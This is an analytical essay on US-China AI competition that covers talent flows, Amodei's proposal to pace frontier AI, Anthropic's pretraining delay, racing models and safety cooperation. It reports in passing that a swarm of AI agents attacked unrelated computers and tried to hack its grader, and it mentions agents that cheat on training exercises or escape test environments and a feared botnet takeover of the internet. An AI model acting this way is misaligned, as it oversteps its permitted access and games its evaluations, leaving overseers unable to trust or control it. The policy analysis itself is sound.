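Several researchers argue that keeping Chinese scientists out of the United States would help Beijing. In a CSET paper on China's approach to technology talent, Zwetsloot found that Chinese officials see America's ability to attract and keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their ambitions. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that American universities and companies have gained more from Chinese students than the debate about security risks suggests. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls the American AI industry "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent".

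Driving out researchers who have already settled in America would reduce its talent slowly. If Chinese researchers are a quarter of America's top talent and about 2% of them leave each year, doubling that rate would increase the annual loss by a little over half a percent of the country's top researchers. Deterring new students would do more damage over time, because they would have become the next cohort. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that American border officers had questioned quite a few Chinese graduate students and refused entry to some, which it suggested might have kept some Chinese AI experts away. But the fall in America's share between 2019 and 2022 can't be attributed to screening alone, because the pandemic closed borders in the same years and China's own AI industry was growing.

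A researcher who can't get into the United States may go to Britain, Canada or Singapore, so America's loss would not be an equal gain for China. Zwetsloot expects one-sided American restrictions on Chinese talent to fail because the same people can learn much the same things in allied countries. He recommends working with allies and avoiding broad restrictions.

China's travel rules may discourage the AI researchers it wants back from returning. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home, but that the moves might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese engineer in California considering an offer from Alibaba now has to expect that he, and perhaps his wife and children, will need permission to travel. Bloomberg warned in May that the curbs could also push ambitious engineers in China to go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important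 enough to stop.

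## Using the lead over China as time for safety work

Washington and Beijing guard know-how mostly for power or self-reliance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another reason in a September 2026 essay: a country with a large enough lead can slow down. If American labs are six months ahead, they could spend part of that time making their models safer and still be in front. In a sequel on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next big training run.

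### The proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which he thinks has made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

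He thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and researchers could have learned little from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He writes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels, alignment research (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

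The plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so the evaluators can check whether the lab keeps its promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support because some agreements are legally difficult. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this last step as a ladder with four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

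In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing in the second step "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. His proposal to slow down therefore includes measures to widen the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay also supports three bills on chip controls.

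Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he also says that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a lead of six and a half months, the United States would need a lead two to four times as long to cover the slowdown he wants, unless China slowed down too.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but has put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It will wait longer if its security and alignment are not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun to require restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also trying out a 14-day wait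 after training ends before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable, so that researchers have time to study the new model.

Some of these measures protect the lead as well as the public. A restricted cluster makes it harder for spies to steal weights, and so does fixing internal vulnerabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports the repair of more than 18,000 such vulnerabilities.

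*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, in the filing for its stock market listing, which the blogger presents as a sign that the November announcement was partly marketing. But the filing also makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, as the blogger accepts. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm future delays if they see the company's training plans.

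The six-week pause in pretraining probably weakened Anthropic's position against OpenAI more than against China. In a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up half of it. This is why he wants a law that binds every frontier lab, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors.

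### Why six weeks may delay danger by only a few days

A six-week delay would have used up about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead if Anthropic and every other American lab had stopped all work for those six weeks while Chinese labs carried on.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's forecasting model, the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still run small experiments, improve existing models and use those models to write code. They will have better methods when pretraining starts in January than they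 had in November, so the new model will be late but somewhat better than it would have been.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. SemiAnalysis expected pretraining to use about 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. If stopping it slows a lab's progress by 7%, a six-week pause would set the lab back about three days (0.07 × 42 days). The AI Futures Project uses a far more detailed model, so the close match is partly luck.

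Lifland expects much more from the waiting periods:

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
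| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's estimates for the waits are generous, since the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

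If the three-day estimate is right, the delay used up between 1% and 2% of the American lead and postponed dangerous capabilities very little. The six extra weeks are still worth having to secure the servers before training starts, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### The racing model

Amodei's rule that the leader can slow down only by as much as it leads resembles a result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The paper, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

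In the two-team version, each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the larger c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

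Suppose both teams know each other's skill, and the leader's is greater by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ, and that is then its expected payoff. It stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which means

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore take precautions of up to Δ/e, capped at 1. If enmity is total (e = 1), this limit equals its lead, which is Amodei's rule. If e is one half, the limit is twice its lead, because a follower less bothered by losing would rather let the leader finish safely than take a reckless risk to beat it.

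The formula also shows how widening a lead could backfire. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader increases its lead to 0.4 by measures that raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

The most surprising result of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is that more information can make disaster more likely. In one case, two teams have total enmity, and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. If neither team knows even its own skill, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 8%. If each also knows the other's, it is about 23%. The danger comes from close races, in which teams that can see they are nearly level keep cutting precautions to get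 ahead. When skill varies less, learning about the rival's progress can make no difference or even reduce the risk.

The model simplifies by assuming that one team wins everything, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that every precaution slows a team down. Better security, for example, may slow a lab but also stop its rival from speeding up. The model also fixes each team's skill, so nobody can catch up by copying, and assumes both teams agree on how much danger remains at a given level of precaution. If the follower doesn't believe in the danger at all, it takes no precautions, and the leader can then take only Δ of precaution without losing the race, however low the enmity is.

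### How large a lead is enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. American policy implies that a larger lead is always better. She thinks this view comes more from fear than evidence, because people who see that Chinese models are months behind point instead to China's engineers, electricity or open-weight models. She argues that most of these strengths would matter little during a slowdown. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

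She is right about the policy debate, though Amodei does imply an answer in his first essay. The lead has to be at least as long as the slowdown, minus any time China loses as a result. ChinaTalk argues that China could lose a lot of time. It estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. An American slowdown would leave them with less to follow.

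In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, labs hold finished models back longer to test them. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American ones, an extra six-month wait would set them back by about as much as it delayed American public releases, and the true gap might even widen. But the wait would only give labs more time for testing, and would not slow the growth of capabilities inside them.

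In the other, American labs limit how much compute they spend on research, or how far they let AI automate it. ChinaTalk expects this to use up much of the lead, but not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. On the Institute for Progress's estimate of a little over three months per doubling of compute, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose about half of a 6.5-month lead.

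Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts less weight on the length of the lead in months. He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lower ratio than the Institute for Progress's 16. He expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, since it determines how many AI researchers a country can run. He also considers whether China might pool its compute while American companies could not. That worry seems serious, because if five American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a fully pooled China.

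These arguments suggest that the United States could slow down for a few months without falling behind China. Lifland doubts that would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead would allow, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

### Whether a wider lead would provoke China

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors describe three dangers of racing for superintelligence: a country that races may lose, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI that wins it. They want the United States to work on safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. Their advice is compatible with slowing down but hard to combine with Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead.

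Their argument about war depends on how a rival perceives the lead. AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger. If one came to believe that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might consider striking first. Even a mistaken fear of this could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

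Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also make them careless about losing control of AI. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage he wants. Anthropic had already given its answer in a policy paper, arguing that democracies are most likely to engage successfully with China on safety if America has defended its advantage in compute. This is possible, since a government that can't win has more to gain from rules that bind the winner, but it also has more reason to suspect that the rules are meant to keep it behind.

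Beijing's early reaction fits the suspicion better. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times calling the September proposal an attempt to curb China's development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". China responded to earlier controls by investing in self-reliance and open models, which is much milder than a sprint to superintelligence. The newspaper's criticism is weak evidence of what the government would do if the US lead became very large.

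The New Indian Express describes a newer model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, that points to a similar conclusion. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. This suggests that showing Beijing convincing evidence of danger could do more for safety than another round of chip controls. The newspaper criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

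### Whether China would match a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

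The disagreement is partly about what each side would learn from a pause. An American pause would be a believable signal because the United States would give up some of its lead to make it. But if China doubts the danger, it may see the pause simply as a chance to catch up. Because Chinese labs are behind, China would also have to do very little to match a pause at first. Nobody could tell whether Beijing would have its labs stop at the American level until they reached it, and by then the United States would have used up its lead.

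Both sides would also need to check compliance. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a joint pause of a couple of years with elaborate measures against cheating. Amodei takes the arms treaties of the 1970s as his model for a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles those treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Limits on chips would be easier to check than limits on research, though even those checks can be rough, as the wide range in the satellite estimate of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia shows.

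American politics may be a more immediate obstacle than China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within two days. Within three days, Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax". Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he opposed slowing development on the grounds that the United States could not risk losing its lead. Amodei points out that the White House has since advocated, in the Accord on Super Intelligence, steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

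### The talks of 2026

The two governments have made limited progress. Trump and Xi have agreed to regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. During Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. China is also promoting a global AI cooperation organisation and, according to its top diplomat, is speeding up work to establish it.

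A hotline is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that American spies had done it, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake. But the call would help only if Beijing believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably blame a rogue agent too.

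The November meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have produced anything larger on AI than the September hotline. When Amodei published his sequel on November 30, he was still applauding the White House for the hotline. That evidence is indirect, and the governments may have agreed on technical work without publicizing it much. American and Chinese officials spent part of their July meetings in Chengdu arguing about distillation, so the two governments have to discuss shared dangers while also dealing with the complaint about stolen know-how.

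### What secrecy costs safety cooperation

Amodei's theory of how a careful company improves its industry depends on openness. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. A policy of keeping know-how secret conflicts with this, because much safety knowledge is also knowledge of how to build models.

Anthropic's safety work overlaps with the data recipes that labs guard most closely. To improve alignment, it is revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data, according to Mynavi News. If Anthropic found that a kind of exercise taught its agents to cheat, it could warn Chinese labs only by revealing something about its exercises. A full account of why a swarm of agents attacked its grader would raise the same problem. Even a good test for dangerous hacking skills can help a rival measure its progress in acquiring them.

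Rules on both sides add to the difficulty. An American researcher who wants to discuss training methods with a Chinese colleague has to consider export law, even though no control list yet names AI models. The Chinese colleague may need permission to travel to the meeting, and Beijing's draft list would require a licence to export the training methods of China's largest models. Lawyers will often advise both researchers against such discussions.

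Amodei's most promising safeguard, embedding evaluators in labs, has the same problem. These evaluators can check a lab's promises because they see nearly everything its staff see. No American or Chinese lab would give that access to an evaluator from the other country. Each government would have to rely on the other country's own evaluators to check its labs, or on a neutral body that both governments trusted with their secrets, and neither arrangement exists.

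Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent for sharing safety measures with a rival. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of American bombs, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The idea was useful by itself and revealed little about how to build a bomb. But when China asked for help with similar locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

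AI safety knowledge also differs in how much it gives away. The US and China could share reports of agents escaping their test environments, safety test results, and advice on shutting down a runaway system with little effect on either side's lead. Sharing training methods that make a model reliably honest would give away more, because customers and armed forces both want reliable models. If models of AI races are right, the information that gives away little also matters most, since a follower's belief in the danger affects how much safety work the leader can do without being overtaken. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information concerns how far ahead each side is, which public benchmarks already show fairly well. Evidence that a certain kind of system is dangerous, by contrast, gives both sides a reason to slow down.
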